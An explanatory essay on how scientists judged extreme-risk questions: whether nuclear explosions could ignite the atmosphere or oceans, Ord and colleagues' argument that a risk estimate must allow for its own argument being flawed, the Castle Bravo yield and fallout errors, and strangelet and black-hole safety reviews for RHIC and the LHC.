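On 31 January 1950 President Truman announced that the United States would develop the hydrogen bomb. Physicists expected it to be about a thousand times as powerful as the Trinity bomb, and its reactions were closer to those possible in air and water. Teller wanted someone to study the danger again and chose Gregory Breit of Yale, whom he considered "the most conscientious, meticulous and painstaking of physicists".

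Breit was an expert on nuclear resonances, which Bethe had named as the main danger. He and Eugene Wigner had worked out the theory of them in 1936. Although Teller chose him as examiner, Breit was notoriously hard to please and something of an outsider. He had led the early work on fast neutrons until Oppenheimer took over from him in 1942, and then spent the rest of the war on mines, fuses and artillery.

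In *Gregory Breit*, a memoir of his former teacher, Hull (1998) describes how the group set up a secret room at Yale for the calculations. Breit worried that someone might listen through an air vent, so Hull built an oscillator that wailed in the vent during meetings. Breit concluded that hydrogen bombs would not start runaway reactions, provided that some new experiments turned out well, and they did. Hull's account shows that a very good physicist studied the problem carefully, but it gives no numbers, so readers can't use it to check the answer.

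### Measuring the nitrogen reaction at Oak Ridge

The new experiments were almost certainly those at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where wartime machines called calutrons had separated the uranium for the Hiroshima bomb. Their huge magnets were now available for research. Alexander Zucker arrived in August 1950, having just finished his doctorate. By November, according to a history by Y-12, the plant that housed the magnets, he and Royce Jones had a working source of nitrogen atoms with three electrons removed. Zucker wanted to accelerate the nitrogen in a cyclotron, which uses a magnetic field to keep charged particles circling as they gain energy. The energy they can reach in a given machine grows with the square of their charge, so removing three electrons instead of one gives nine times as much.

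Work on the new cyclotron began in the spring of 1951. The team took about nine months to design, build and install the 63-inch machine, which fitted into a gap in one of the calutron magnets. Zucker and Harry Reynolds then used it to measure the nitrogen reaction and concluded that its cross section was too small for ignition to be a credible threat. Wiescher says the cyclotron began operating in 1952. The first full-scale hydrogen bomb test, Mike, took place on 1 November of that year. The measurement may have come before the test, but neither account gives its date.

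By Y-12's account, Zucker's assignment was to find out whether a hydrogen bomb could ignite the air. But Zucker himself recalled, according to Wiescher and Langanke, that for security reasons nobody told the experimenters directly why the data were wanted. If he remembered correctly, the measurement is more trustworthy, because the experimenters had no particular result to hope for. Physicists had also considered fusion between oxygen nuclei in seawater, and the same accelerator made it possible to measure that reaction.

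Accounts differ on how the nitrogen result compared with the 1946 estimate. Wiescher writes that Zucker confirmed Teller's estimates of the fusion rate. In their joint article, Wiescher and Langanke write that fusion turned out to be less likely than Teller and his colleagues had assumed.

*Nuclear Reactions with Energetic Nitrogen Ions* (Reynolds, Scott and Zucker, 1953), from the Oak Ridge group, does not settle the matter. The group bombarded various targets with nitrogen ions for up to half an hour, then used a Geiger counter to identify the radioactive products by how fast they decayed. Their beam reached 30 MeV. When a moving nitrogen nucleus hits one at rest, only half of its energy is available for a reaction, so nitrogen-nitrogen collisions had up to 15 MeV available, well above the Coulomb barrier. These energies were in the right range for testing LA-602.

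Reynolds and colleagues gave only relative yields, measured against the sodium that the beam produced in carbon. Their nitrogen target, tantalum nitride, was contaminated with carbon and oxygen. Their Geiger counter detected only radioactive products, so it could not register the reaction that LA-602 treated as the most dangerous, which produces stable magnesium-24. One of the two products they measured from nitrogen on nitrogen was nitrogen-13, which forms when a neutron moves from one nucleus to the other. That reaction releases only about 0.3 MeV and is not fusion.

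Later experiments supplied the missing measurements. Switkowski, Stokstad and Wieland measured fusion at low energies and analysed the neutron transfer separately in *Measurement of fusion cross sections for 14N + 14N* (1976). *Reaction Cross-Sections for N-14 + N-14* (DeYoung and Kolata, 1982) covered collision energies from 7 to 25 MeV in steps of about 0.25 MeV, using gamma rays to track eleven product nuclei. This range includes most of the collisions that would matter in air at a temperature of 10 MeV. The total fusion cross section levelled off at a lower value than DeYoung and Kolata expected from earlier work on similar nuclei. For nuclei of about this size, the peak is usually close to 1 barn, half of the 2 barns assumed in LA-602.

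The two accounts are consistent. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller chose 2 barns as an upper limit on the cross section, and the limit was sound because the true value is about half that. Halving the cross section doubles the safety factor from 1.6 to 3.2.

### What it would take to burn an ocean

The experiments could not rule out the "less simple mode of burning" that LA-602 had left open. Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, physicists at the Livermore weapons laboratory, addressed the general problem after H. C. Dudley had publicly called for a new calculation on a modern computer. In *Necessary conditions for the initiation and propagation of nuclear-detonation waves*, Weaver and Wood (1979) asked what an atmosphere or ocean would have to be like for a nuclear-detonation wave to travel through it over any distance, rather than starting from a particular bomb. In such a wave, a shock heats the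 material ahead of it until it burns, and the burning drives the shock onwards.

They distinguished two classes of these waves. In one, the burning matter and the radiation passing through it are at about the same temperature, which requires matter thick enough to hold the radiation in. In the other, the matter is much hotter than the radiation, as in LA-602, where the air is transparent to radiation. They also calculated the effect of fast fusion products causing further fusions directly, without first heating the surrounding material. They concluded that neither the atmosphere nor the oceans could sustain a nuclear detonation wave "under any circumstances".

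In real seawater, only about one hydrogen atom in 6,000 is deuterium. In the calculation, a detonation could spread through the ocean only when that share was raised twentyfold, to one in 300. Two deuterium nuclei must meet to fuse, so the fusion rate grows with the square of their share, and twenty times as much deuterium gives four hundred times as much heat. The radiation loss hardly changes, because it comes mostly from electrons deflected by oxygen nuclei.

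Even this imaginary ocean would need a trigger of 20 million megatons, 400,000 times the yield of the Soviet test of 1961. Weaver and Wood called this amount of energy "fantastic". The asteroid that killed the dinosaurs probably released about six times as much, but spread it through so much rock and water that the temperature stayed far too low for fusion.

Weaver and Wood's result covers fires that spread without limit, but does not by itself exclude the smaller disaster mentioned in LA-602, a fire that goes out after a few hundred metres. They weren't entirely independent, since Wood was a protégé of Teller's. But they published in *Physical Review A*, which any physicist could read, so critics could examine their reasoning, which had been impossible with Breit's.

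### The mistake found in 2026

Breit, Weaver and Wood made their own calculations, and apparently nobody reworked the curves in LA-602 until 2026. Someone then tried to reproduce them with help from an AI model and could not get the same minimum. The discrepancy came from the lagging temperature of the electrons. LA-602 gives the correct equation for it, but the curve that Konopinski and his colleagues plotted does not follow from that equation, and they used the curve to calculate the safety factor. Nobody knows why they plotted it wrongly.

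The mistake made the air look more dangerous than it is, because the electrons on the plotted curve are too cool and so radiate too little. Correcting the curve raises the minimum safety factor above 1.6, and a rough check with present-day formulas for the two energy flows puts it near 2. With a more realistic cross section of 1 barn, the factor would be about 4. A proper calculation of tunnelling through the Coulomb barrier raises it further, as does a fuller treatment of how very fast electrons radiate.

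An error of the same size in the other direction would have reduced the factor from 1.6 to about 1.3, and the conclusion would still have held. But the mistake affected the part of the calculation with the narrowest margin, and it went unnoticed for eighty years.

The safety factor applies only where X-rays can escape. For regions too large for X-rays to escape, the recalculation quantifies the argument about trapped radiation in the introduction to LA-602. At 17 million degrees, the highest temperature such a region could reach, the Coulomb barrier makes nitrogen fusion slower by a factor of about 10^160 than if every contact between nuclei led to fusion. At that rate, not even one pair of nuclei in the whole atmosphere would be likely to fuse within the age of the universe.

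Compressing the air would not raise the temperature much, because the temperature grows only with the fourth root of the density. Air compressed to seven times its normal density would reach about 27 million degrees, still far too cold. The argument uses the Coulomb barrier and the total energy stored in nitrogen, but not the temperature of the electrons, so the plotting mistake does not affect it.

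Research on fusion power supports the same conclusion. Engineers want a cheap fuel that keeps itself hot, so they have calculated how much heat many candidates would produce and how much they would lose to radiation. When nuclei and electrons share their heat in the ordinary way, only fuels containing deuterium produce more than they lose.

### Two thousand explosions

Since Trinity, governments have set off more than two thousand nuclear explosions, and none has ignited the atmosphere. Statistically, this record is only limited evidence of safety. About three-quarters of the explosions were underground, which leaves some five hundred in the air or close to it. If each of those were an independent trial, the absence of any ignition would show with 95 per cent confidence only that the risk per explosion was below about 0.6 per cent, a limit far too high to establish that a test was acceptably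 safe for the planet.

The explosions aren't really independent trials, though. Whether a given bomb ignites the air depends on physics and hardly on luck, so we learn little from the hundredth 20-kiloton explosion that we didn't learn from the first. Most of the information comes from the hottest and largest bombs, up to the 50-megaton test of 1961. Unlike a calculation, the tests would also have exposed a dangerous reaction that no physicist had thought of. But they cannot show what would happen with a bomb far larger than any yet built.

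Another difficulty is that people can examine the safety record of nuclear tests only if their planet survived. They would therefore find a clean record whether the risk had been large or small, however many tests there had been. Suppose a thousand civilizations each carried out the same series of tests, and the series had a 99 per cent chance of destroying the planet. About ten civilizations would survive, and all ten would have a perfect safety record.

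One reply is that if the tests had been so dangerous, most of the people who ever lived in such civilizations would have lived before the tests or after only a few of them, so it would be surprising to find ourselves after two thousand tests. This has some force, but it depends on treating our place in history as a random draw, and philosophers disagree about whether that is legitimate.

Evidence that people would have survived to see is more useful. A bomb that came close to igniting the air might have burned some of the nitrogen around it and released more energy than its own fuel could supply, and instruments would have recorded the excess. Castle Bravo, the most famous bomb to exceed its predicted yield by a wide margin, was tested in 1954 and got the extra energy from its own fuel, not from the air. The laboratory measurements of nitrogen fusion also avoid the survivorship problem, since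 a different result would not have killed the experimenters. Bethe's comparison with the stars avoids it too, because our survival does not depend on whether nitrogen burns easily in a distant star.

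## The chance that a safety argument is itself wrong

If the plotting mistake in LA-602 had been larger and had made air look safer instead of more dangerous, Konopinski, Marvin and Teller would have reported a nonexistent safety margin just as confidently.

An argument error is a flaw in the theory, model or arithmetic behind a risk estimate. An estimate of one in a billion does not include the chance that the estimate itself is wrong, which may be far more than one in a billion. In *Probing the Improbable* (2008), Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, all then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, worked out what this means for very unlikely disasters.

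### What a reported probability leaves out

Suppose a scientific report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Strictly, this is the chance of catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. Anyone deciding whether to go ahead needs the overall chance, which also covers the possibility that the argument is flawed:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

X means that the catastrophe happens, A means that the argument is sound, and the vertical bar means "given that". P(X | A) is the probability given in the report. The reader has to estimate the other terms, because no argument can fully allow for its own failure.

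Ord and colleagues give an example in which a safety argument has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed. They suppose that, if it is flawed, the chance of disaster is also one in a thousand.

| | Chance of this case | Chance of disaster in this case | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argument sound | 0.999 | 1 in a billion | about 1 in a billion |
| Argument flawed | 0.001 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |

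The total is just over one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure, and almost all of it comes from the bottom row. If the scientists refined their estimate from one in a billion to one in a trillion, the total would still be about one in a million. But if a careful check cut the chance of a flaw to one in 10,000, the total would fall tenfold.

A reported probability becomes less informative as it gets smaller. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), a legal paper, mentions a talk in which the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10^-40 for disasters at particle colliders. No human argument is reliable enough to establish that the real chance of anything is that low. The same goes for Bethe's statement that igniting the atmosphere was "simply impossible". If he was right about the physics, P(X | A) is zero, but the bottom row of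 the table still applies.

Ord and colleagues accept that, for ordinary risks, doubt about an argument could lower the estimated risk as easily as raise it. But if the reported chance is already one in a billion, the true chance can be only slightly lower, while it could be much higher. For the same reason, the adjustment hardly matters for larger risks, where it might change 10 per cent into 10.001 per cent.

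### Theory, model and calculation

Ord and colleagues divide an argument into theory, model and calculation. To work out whether an asteroid will hit the Earth, an astronomer starts with a theory of gravity. The model applies that theory to particular bodies with measured positions and speeds, and leaves out whatever seems irrelevant, such as the asteroid's internal structure. The calculation then uses the model to produce a number. The theory and the model needn't be exactly true, only accurate enough for the question. Newton's mechanics is adequate for most asteroids but not for the electrons in an atom.

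The chance that the whole argument is sound is then

P(A) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate, given the theory) × P(calculation correct)

If the theory, the model and the calculation have a 99.9, 99 and 99.9 per cent chance of being right, the argument has a 1.2 per cent chance of failing somewhere, and most of that comes from the model. Analysts usually distinguish only between uncertainty about a model and uncertainty about the numbers that go into it. That leaves out mistakes in arithmetic and theories that everybody accepts but that turn out to be wrong.

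Lord Kelvin's estimate of the age of the Earth is an example of a failed theory. He calculated from the flow of heat out of the ground that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old, about a hundredth of its real age. His calculation did not include the heat from radioactive decay, which nobody had discovered yet. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 through a calculation error, because one program produced imperial units and another expected metric ones.

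The doubts about LA-602 fall into the same groups. Teller's remark to Fermi about long extrapolations from known facts was a doubt about theory. The "less simple mode of burning" that the three men could not rule out was a possible gap in their model. The curve corrected in 2026 contained a calculation error.

### How often arguments fail

To estimate how often scientific arguments fail, Ord and colleagues start with the rate at which journals retract papers. An analysis of a large biomedical database found about 6 retractions per 100,000 papers. The analysts estimated that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal's papers received as much scrutiny as those in the leading journals. Most retractions result from honest mistakes, and many flawed papers are never retracted.

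People also make mistakes in simple arithmetic. Hospital staff get the dose of a drug wrong about 1 to 2 per cent of the time, although lives depend on it. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11 per cent of the statistical results contained errors, mostly in rounding or copying. Ord and colleagues conclude that a reasonable guess for people who assess risks is one mistake per thousand simple calculations. At that rate, an argument with twenty such calculations would have about a 2 per cent chance of containing a mistake.

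None of this evidence comes from physicists calculating whether a bomb could destroy the world. They are probably better at arithmetic than nurses working in a hurry, and they have more time to check. Ord and colleagues admit that the hard sciences may be less prone to error than applied ones, but they doubt that the difference is many powers of ten. The mistake in LA-602 lasted eighty years, which suggests they are right.

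The figures also measure different things, since journals retract papers for serious flaws, while most slips in arithmetic are harmless. Both quantities in the bottom row of the table must refer to the same sort of flaw, because combining the high rate of slips with the high danger from a flaw that overturns the conclusion would exaggerate the risk. If any slip counts, LA-602 was certainly flawed, but the slip made disaster no more likely. If only a flaw that overturns the conclusion counts, the chance of one is much smaller, but disaster becomes a serious possibility when there is one.

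### Castle Bravo

Ord and colleagues' main example of a failed model is the American test Castle Bravo, on 1 March 1954. Mike, tested in 1952, had used liquid deuterium and filled a three-storey building. Bravo used a solid fuel, lithium deuteride, which might allow a bomb that an aircraft could carry. A neutron that strikes a lithium nucleus can break it up and release tritium, the heaviest form of hydrogen. Tritium fuses with deuterium much more readily than deuterium fuses with itself.

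Natural lithium is mostly lithium-7, with a small share of the lighter lithium-6. Bravo's designers relied on lithium-6, which made up 40 per cent of the lithium in their fuel, according to Brookings' *Castle Bravo*. They assumed that the rest, lithium-7, would contribute almost nothing. But fast neutrons broke up the lithium-7 too, producing helium, more tritium and another neutron. According to *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022), the lithium-7 contributed more energy than the lithium-6 did.

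Wellerstein (2014), in *Castle Bravo at 60*, gives the predicted yield as 6 megatons, and Ord and colleagues give a range of 4 to 8. Bravo released 15 megatons, two and a half times the central prediction and more than any other American test. Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, imagines a far worse version that he calls "Castle Bravissimo". Ord and colleagues blame the model because the designers knew the relevant physics but left out a reaction. (They describe the missing reaction as a decay, although lithium-7 is stable and breaks up only when something hits it. This is a flaw in their paper, but a harmless one.)

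The device stood on an artificial islet on the reef of Bikini Atoll, in the Marshall Islands. The explosion left a crater a mile wide and threw radioactive coral high into the stratosphere. Within hours it was falling on inhabited atolls to the east. *Castle Bravo*, an official history by Kunkle and Ristvet (2013), reports that the task force evacuated Rongelap, Rongerik and Utirik, and that about 665 islanders received excessive doses of radiation. The fallout also reached a Japanese fishing boat, the *Fortunate Dragon*. One crew member later died, and Wellerstein writes that people still dispute whether radiation or medical treatment killed him. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* says that the fallout covered 7,000 square miles, and that the outcry contributed to the 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere.

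Kunkle and Ristvet reject the two popular explanations for Bravo's fallout on the islands, an unexpectedly large yield and a change in the wind. In the upper air, where it mattered, the wind differed from the forecast by only about 10 degrees, well within the normal error. The story that it changed, which Wellerstein repeats, goes back to a press release by Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission. A smaller explosion would not have spared the islands either, because the size of a mushroom cloud does not depend strongly on yield. Another test in the series, with a yield of 7 megatons, produced a cloud similar to Bravo's.

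The mistake that hurt people was in the fallout prediction. Monitors had found puzzlingly little fallout after Mike, and most of the debris seemed to have vanished into the upper atmosphere. Wellerstein suggests instead that they found little because they had mapped only the upwind side. Partly because of Mike, the planners of Castle thought the people of the nearby atolls could stay at home. At midnight before the test, officers considered the winds in the lower air and concluded that no fallout should reach Rongelap, even in the most pessimistic case of a 10-knot wind blowing towards it. They were right that the low winds posed no danger, but the fallout on Rongelap came from the upper part of the cloud and fell from the stratosphere much sooner than they expected.

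### A best estimate and a safety bound

Ord compares the ignition calculation with the one for Bravo. American physicists made both of these important predictions about thermonuclear reactions, and got the first right and the second wrong. Ord praises them for taking Teller's worry about ignition seriously. Teller recalled in an interview for Web of Stories that Compton saw the worry as one of the main arguments for a separate laboratory. But wartime secrecy prevented any outside review, and the physicists had an obvious motive to find that their bomb was safe. They spent much longer on the Bravo calculation and knew more about fusion by then, yet they made a serious error. Ord thinks the chance of a major error in the ignition calculation should have been below 1 per cent, and he is not convinced that it was.

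Two cases are very weak evidence of an error rate. Someone who began with no idea of the rate and saw one failure in two attempts could be 95 per cent confident only that it lay between about 9 and 91 per cent. Ord also picked Bravo because it went wrong. The prediction for Mike was close, with 10 megatons expected and 10.4 produced. But Bravo was not an isolated case, since most of the Castle tests exceeded expectations.

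More importantly, the two calculations had different aims. Bravo's designers wanted an accurate prediction, so an error in either direction would count as a failure. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller wanted to show that the atmosphere could not ignite. LA-602 would be terrible as a best estimate, but its deliberate exaggerations don't weaken its conclusion because they all make ignition look more likely. Hawkins's account suggests that the wartime calculation worked in the same way. If Bravo's designers had been equally pessimistic about their fuel, they would have assumed that all the lithium could produce tritium, and lithium-7 could not have surprised them.

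The bomb's designers also calculated an upper limit on its yield. Kunkle and Ristvet report that on 18 February 1954 Los Alamos sent the task force a maximum yield for use in safety planning, along with a much lower figure for the most likely yield. The actual yield of 15 megatons exceeded the most likely figure but was within the maximum. William Ogle, who led the scientific group, had already ordered aircraft to keep a distance that allowed for an even larger yield, which may have saved lives. Kunkle worked at Los Alamos and Ristvet at a defence agency, which may have made them generous to the designers, but they cite the message by date and file number.

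The fallout prediction is a better comparison with LA-602, and it supports Ord. The officers at the midnight briefing also argued that something terrible would not happen, and they also used a deliberately pessimistic assumption. But that assumption was about the low winds, and their mistake was about the stratosphere. Ord and colleagues warn that choosing the worst values consistent with the data does not protect an argument whose theory, model or arithmetic is wrong.

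LA-602 was well protected against some errors of this kind. An overlooked reaction between nitrogen nuclei, like the overlooked lithium-7 reaction, would probably have done no harm, because the three men already assumed that every contact led to fusion and released 17.7 MeV. LA-602 was less protected against a mistake about cooling. If they had overestimated the radiation by a factor of 2.5, as large as the error in Bravo's yield, the correct safety factor under their other assumptions would have been 0.64 instead of 1.6. The atmosphere would still have been safe, because nitrogen is much less reactive than they assumed, but they could not have shown this without putting the Coulomb barrier back into the calculation.

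### How likely is disaster if the argument fails?

The weakest part of Ord and colleagues' method is P(X | not A), the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed. They acknowledge that we have very little idea what value to give it. In their example they chose one in a thousand, which made the total risk one in a million. Choosing one in ten would have made the total one in 10,000, and choosing one in a million would have made it two in a billion, hardly different from the original report's estimate. Someone who already wants to stop an experiment or go ahead with it can therefore pick a value that supports that decision.

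A reader of a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, takes the objection further, arguing that if the physics might be wrong, *not* detonating the bomb might have ignited the atmosphere. On this view, the mere possibility of error gives no reason to think either choice more dangerous than the other.

Ord and colleagues discuss a similar case, dropping a pencil. Nobody can prove that this won't destroy the world, but there is no plausible way it could. Disaster therefore seems just as likely if you hold on to the pencil, and the two possibilities cancel out. The bomb was different in 1942. Physicists knew that fusion could release energy from nitrogen and that fusion needed heat. Exploding the bomb would produce more heat than anyone had ever produced on Earth, while leaving it unexploded would produce none. This difference answers the newsletter's reader, but it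 doesn't tell us how probable ignition was.

Ord and colleagues also apply their reasoning to their own paper. Even if there is a 90 per cent chance that they are wrong and the reported risk of one in a billion should be taken at face value, the remaining 10 per cent chance of a one-in-a-million risk brings the total to about one in ten million, a hundred times the reported figure. But this calculation also uses their guess of one in a thousand, so it won't persuade someone who doubts that guess.

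A better answer is to look for other reasons to expect safety if the argument fails. If LA-602 were worthless, Bethe's comparison with the stars, which depends on quite different assumptions, would still show that air is safe. If each argument had a 1 per cent chance of a fatal flaw, and the flaws were independent, there would be a one in 10,000 chance that both failed. The risk of disaster could be no higher than that, even if disaster were certain whenever both failed, so nobody would have to guess P(X | not A).

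Real arguments are rarely fully independent. The same few physicists discussed both of these, and both used the same nuclear theory. If a flaw in one raised the chance of a flaw in the other to 10 per cent, the limit would be one in 1,000. Neither limit is close to one in a billion. A limit that low requires more independent arguments, or evidence that disaster would be unlikely even if they all failed. As such evidence accumulates, exploding a bomb becomes more like dropping a pencil, because fewer plausible ways remain for it to ignite the air.

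Pessimistic assumptions also help by making more of the possible flaws harmless. Independent recalculation finds mistakes directly, and Ord and colleagues consider it the most effective remedy. Ord suggests that the Manhattan Project could have asked a separate group of its own physicists to study ignition from scratch, and appointed a "red team" to make the best possible case against the test. Both would have been possible without breaking secrecy, but open review would have been better because people inside the same project tend to miss the same mistakes.

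Measurement can replace an assumption. Once experimenters had fired nitrogen at nitrogen, the argument that the atmosphere was safe no longer depended on whether Konopinski and his colleagues had been right to call 2 barns a generous estimate. But an experiment can correct only a number that somebody has thought to question, and Bravo's designers had taken for granted that lithium-7 would not matter.

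## Strangelets and particle colliders: judging a risk when the physics is uncertain

Konopinski, Marvin and Teller could use a worst-case value for every number they lacked, because they understood the forces at work in hot air. In 1999 physicists had to judge a possible catastrophe without that advantage. The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island was about to collide gold nuclei at record energies. The collisions might produce a strangelet, a hypothetical particle that could in principle convert the whole Earth into matter of its own kind. Nobody could calculate from first principles whether such particles exist.

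### What a strangelet would do

Protons and neutrons consist of up and down quarks. A third kind, the strange quark, is heavier, and the known particles that contain it decay within a tiny fraction of a second. In a larger lump, though, strange quarks might last. Identical quarks cannot occupy the same state, so in a dense lump of up and down quarks, many must occupy high-energy states. If some of them turn into strange quarks, they can drop into empty low-energy states. The energy saved might outweigh the extra mass of the strange quarks, and a lump of all three kinds would then be more stable than an ordinary nucleus. The physicist Arnold Bodmer suggested this in 1971, as did Edward Witten in 1984.

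Ordinary matter could survive even if strange matter were more stable. A single strange quark makes a nucleus less stable, so an iron nucleus could turn into strange matter only if dozens of its quarks became strange at almost the same moment.

A strangelet's danger depends on its electric charge. An up quark has a charge of +2/3, and down and strange quarks have −1/3 each, so equal numbers of the three cancel out. Strange quarks are heavier and therefore probably a little scarcer, which would leave a small positive charge. A positive strangelet would repel nuclei, gather electrons and sit in solid matter like an unusual atom. *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, by Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, calculates that a strangelet with six units of charge would fuse with hydrogen at room temperature about once in 10^200,000 seconds. The rate is this low because of the Coulomb barrier,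 the electrical repulsion between nuclei, which also keeps the atmosphere from igniting.

A neutral strangelet would meet no such barrier, and a negative one would attract nuclei. It would absorb one, become positive, capture electrons until it was negative again, and absorb another. Larger strangelets would capture electrons faster, so the growth would be exponential. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, traced this growth to its end. At about a third of a billionth of a gram, the strangelet would be heavy enough to sink through solid rock to the centre of the Earth. At five times that mass, it would be larger than an atom and its charge would no longer matter. It would eventually become a ball about 100 metres in radius, with roughly the mass of the Earth.

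Dar and colleagues thought the planet might explode like a supernova. A calculation from 2026 suggests its destruction would be much slower, because a neutral strangelet at the Earth's centre could grow only as fast as its heat escaped. The strangelet would take about 6 million years to give off more heat than the Earth naturally does, and 400 million to rival sunlight.

Jaffe and colleagues listed four conditions for a disaster. Strange matter must be stable in bulk, and small strangelets must last at least a ten-millionth of a second, long enough to come to rest. Collisions must be able to produce strangelets, and these must be most stable with a negative charge. They considered stability in bulk unlikely but possible. They thought a negative charge extremely unlikely, because the forces that would favour extra strange quarks would also tend to push the strangelet apart. But they knew of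 no absolute barrier to a strangelet's growth if all four conditions held.

### The scare of 1999

In July 1999 *Scientific American* printed a reader's letter about black holes at Brookhaven. Frank Wilczek, a leading theorist of the forces between quarks, replied that RHIC could not make them. But he brought up strangelets and compared them to "ice-9", a fictional substance that freezes an ocean on contact, though he called such a disaster "not plausible". *The Black Hole Case* (Johnson 2009), a legal study of collider risks, reports that questions spread through the media anyway. Before the end of the month Brookhaven's director had asked four physicists, including Wilczek, for a report.

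The four finished by the end of September and saw no reason to delay the machine. Dar and colleagues at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, reached the same conclusion that month. Johnson notes in *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) that CERN could have gained from a delay at Brookhaven. This makes its theorists' conclusion a little more credible, although CERN was also planning similar collisions.

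### Cosmic rays as earlier experiments

Both groups looked for evidence in cosmic rays, which are mostly atomic nuclei from space, some with far more energy than any accelerator can supply. When one of them hits a heavy nucleus, the collision is something like one at RHIC. The argument for safety has four premises: these natural collisions are similar to those in the machine; there have been far more of them; a dangerous strangelet made in one would have had as good a chance to start growing as one made in the machine; and we would have noticed the result.

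The Moon suits this argument because it has no atmosphere to absorb cosmic rays and its soil contains iron. RHIC's experimenters expected about 2 × 10^11 gold collisions in ten years. Over five billion years, cosmic-ray iron nuclei with at least RHIC's energy have hit iron nuclei on the Moon about 2 × 10^22 times, a hundred billion times the number expected at RHIC, and the Moon has not turned into strange matter.

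The Moon's survival is weaker evidence that collisions between gold nuclei are safe. A gold nucleus has 197 protons and neutrons to iron's 56, and nuclei that heavy are about 100,000 times rarer than iron in cosmic rays. They are also so rare in lunar soil that collisions between two of them provide no useful limit on the risk. Anyone who relies on the lunar evidence therefore has to accept iron as a substitute for at least one of the two gold nuclei.

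The premise about an equal chance to grow is weaker still. In a collider, two beams meet head-on at the same speed, so new particles can emerge almost at rest. A cosmic ray strikes a stationary nucleus, so the products tend to move at close to the speed of light. Strangelets are probably no harder to break apart than nuclei, and Dar and colleagues estimated that they would tend to break up in collisions at more than a tenth of the speed of light. If strangelets emerged only from the middle of the debris, where particles move slowest in a collider, those made at RHIC would survive, while those made on the Moon would be moving fast enough to break up.

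Jaffe and colleagues found no physical reason to expect this. They assumed a spread of speeds, and allowed that a strangelet produced on the Moon might be a million times less likely to survive than one produced at RHIC. The limits then depend on which collisions count as equivalent. In the table, "gold" includes other nuclei of similar weight, and the lower energy is that of an older Brookhaven accelerator.

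| Collisions accepted as equivalent | Number on the Moon in 5 billion years | Upper limit on the chance of disaster in RHIC's ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Iron on iron, lower energy | 10^28 | 2 in 100 billion |
| Gold on iron, lower energy | 10^23 | 2 in a million |
| Iron on iron, RHIC energy | 2 × 10^22 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Gold on iron, RHIC energy | 2 × 10^17 | none |

The limit disappears if we count only the collisions most like RHIC's. Jaffe and colleagues took the top row very seriously because theory suggests that strangelets are easier to make at lower energies and that iron is heavy enough. The lunar evidence therefore rests partly on theory. Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, pointed out that the lunar limits fail at any speed if only collisions between two very heavy nuclei make many strangelets. He also objected that a limit of 2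 in 100 billion is only as reliable as the assumptions behind it, and nobody had shown those to be nearly that certain.

### Stars in place of the Moon

Dar and colleagues avoided the problem of speed by considering collisions in space. Occasionally two cosmic rays of nearly equal energy meet almost head-on, and a strangelet from such a collision could be slow. It would drift in the interstellar gas until the gas formed a star, and then consume the star. The star's destruction should look like a supernova, and astronomers see only a few supernovae per thousand years in a galaxy. Dar and colleagues estimated that at most about one star in a thousand can have contained a dangerous strangelet. The chance of making one in a single gold collision must therefore be below 10^-19, and RHIC could run for 500 million years before anyone should expect one.

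This argument also has a gap, because it requires the strangelet to last for millions of years until the star forms. One that decayed after a second would vanish harmlessly in space, but at RHIC it would have time to stop and begin growing. Lunar strangelets would have had as much time, so this gap doesn't weaken the evidence from the Moon. Kent found other gaps that don't depend on a short lifetime. For example, strangelets might break up at lower speeds than Dar and colleagues assumed, or react with the hydrogen in space to form something harmless. They could escape the lunar limits as well if they emerged at just the wrong speeds or formed only when two very heavy nuclei collided. Jaffe and colleagues called the necessary speeds bizarre and the short lifetime contrived, but conceded that there was "no totally satisfactory, totally empirical limit" on the risk.

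Physicists assessing the risk at RHIC relied mainly on the difficulty of making a strangelet at all. A strangelet would be cold and dense, and the collisions are so hot that they compared the task to producing an ice cube in a furnace. A model based on measurements of lighter nuclei predicted one negatively charged strangelet of a plausible size in about 10^46 collisions. Nobody should take that number at face value because, as Ord and colleagues argued, the chance of a flaw in the model is far larger. But even if the model underestimated the probability by a factor of 10^20, RHIC would still be very safe.

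RHIC's results later strengthened the case. *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) reports that RHIC also collided copper nuclei, which are close to iron in weight. The same furnace model described the particles from both copper and gold, which supports using iron as a substitute. The measured spread of speeds was at least as broad as Jaffe and colleagues had assumed.

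Ellis and colleagues were preparing for CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC), whose higher energies weaken the cosmic-ray argument for safety but strengthen the theoretical one. Cosmic rays are rarer at higher energies, so for the LHC's lead collisions Dar and colleagues' safety margin shrinks by a factor of about 50,000, from 500 million years to roughly 10,000 years. Theory predicts fewer strangelets at higher energies, because the debris is at least as hot and its surplus of protons and neutrons is spread more thinly.

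### Black holes that do not evaporate

Wilczek's dismissal of black holes held up less well than his dismissal of strangelets. Johnson writes that advances in string theory later undermined Wilczek's assumptions. In some theories with extra dimensions of space, gravity becomes very strong at short distances, which might allow the LHC to produce microscopic black holes. Physicists expected these to evaporate in about 10^-27 seconds through Hawking radiation, but no experiment had detected that radiation directly.

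In *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, Giddings and Mangano (2008) asked what would happen if black holes made at the LHC did not evaporate. Ellis and colleagues estimate that cosmic rays have already produced the equivalent of 100,000 LHC programmes of collisions on the Earth. But differences in speed again weaken the comparison. A charged black hole made by a cosmic ray would stop inside the Earth or the Sun, but a fast neutral one would pass through both, whereas the LHC might make slow ones that stayed.

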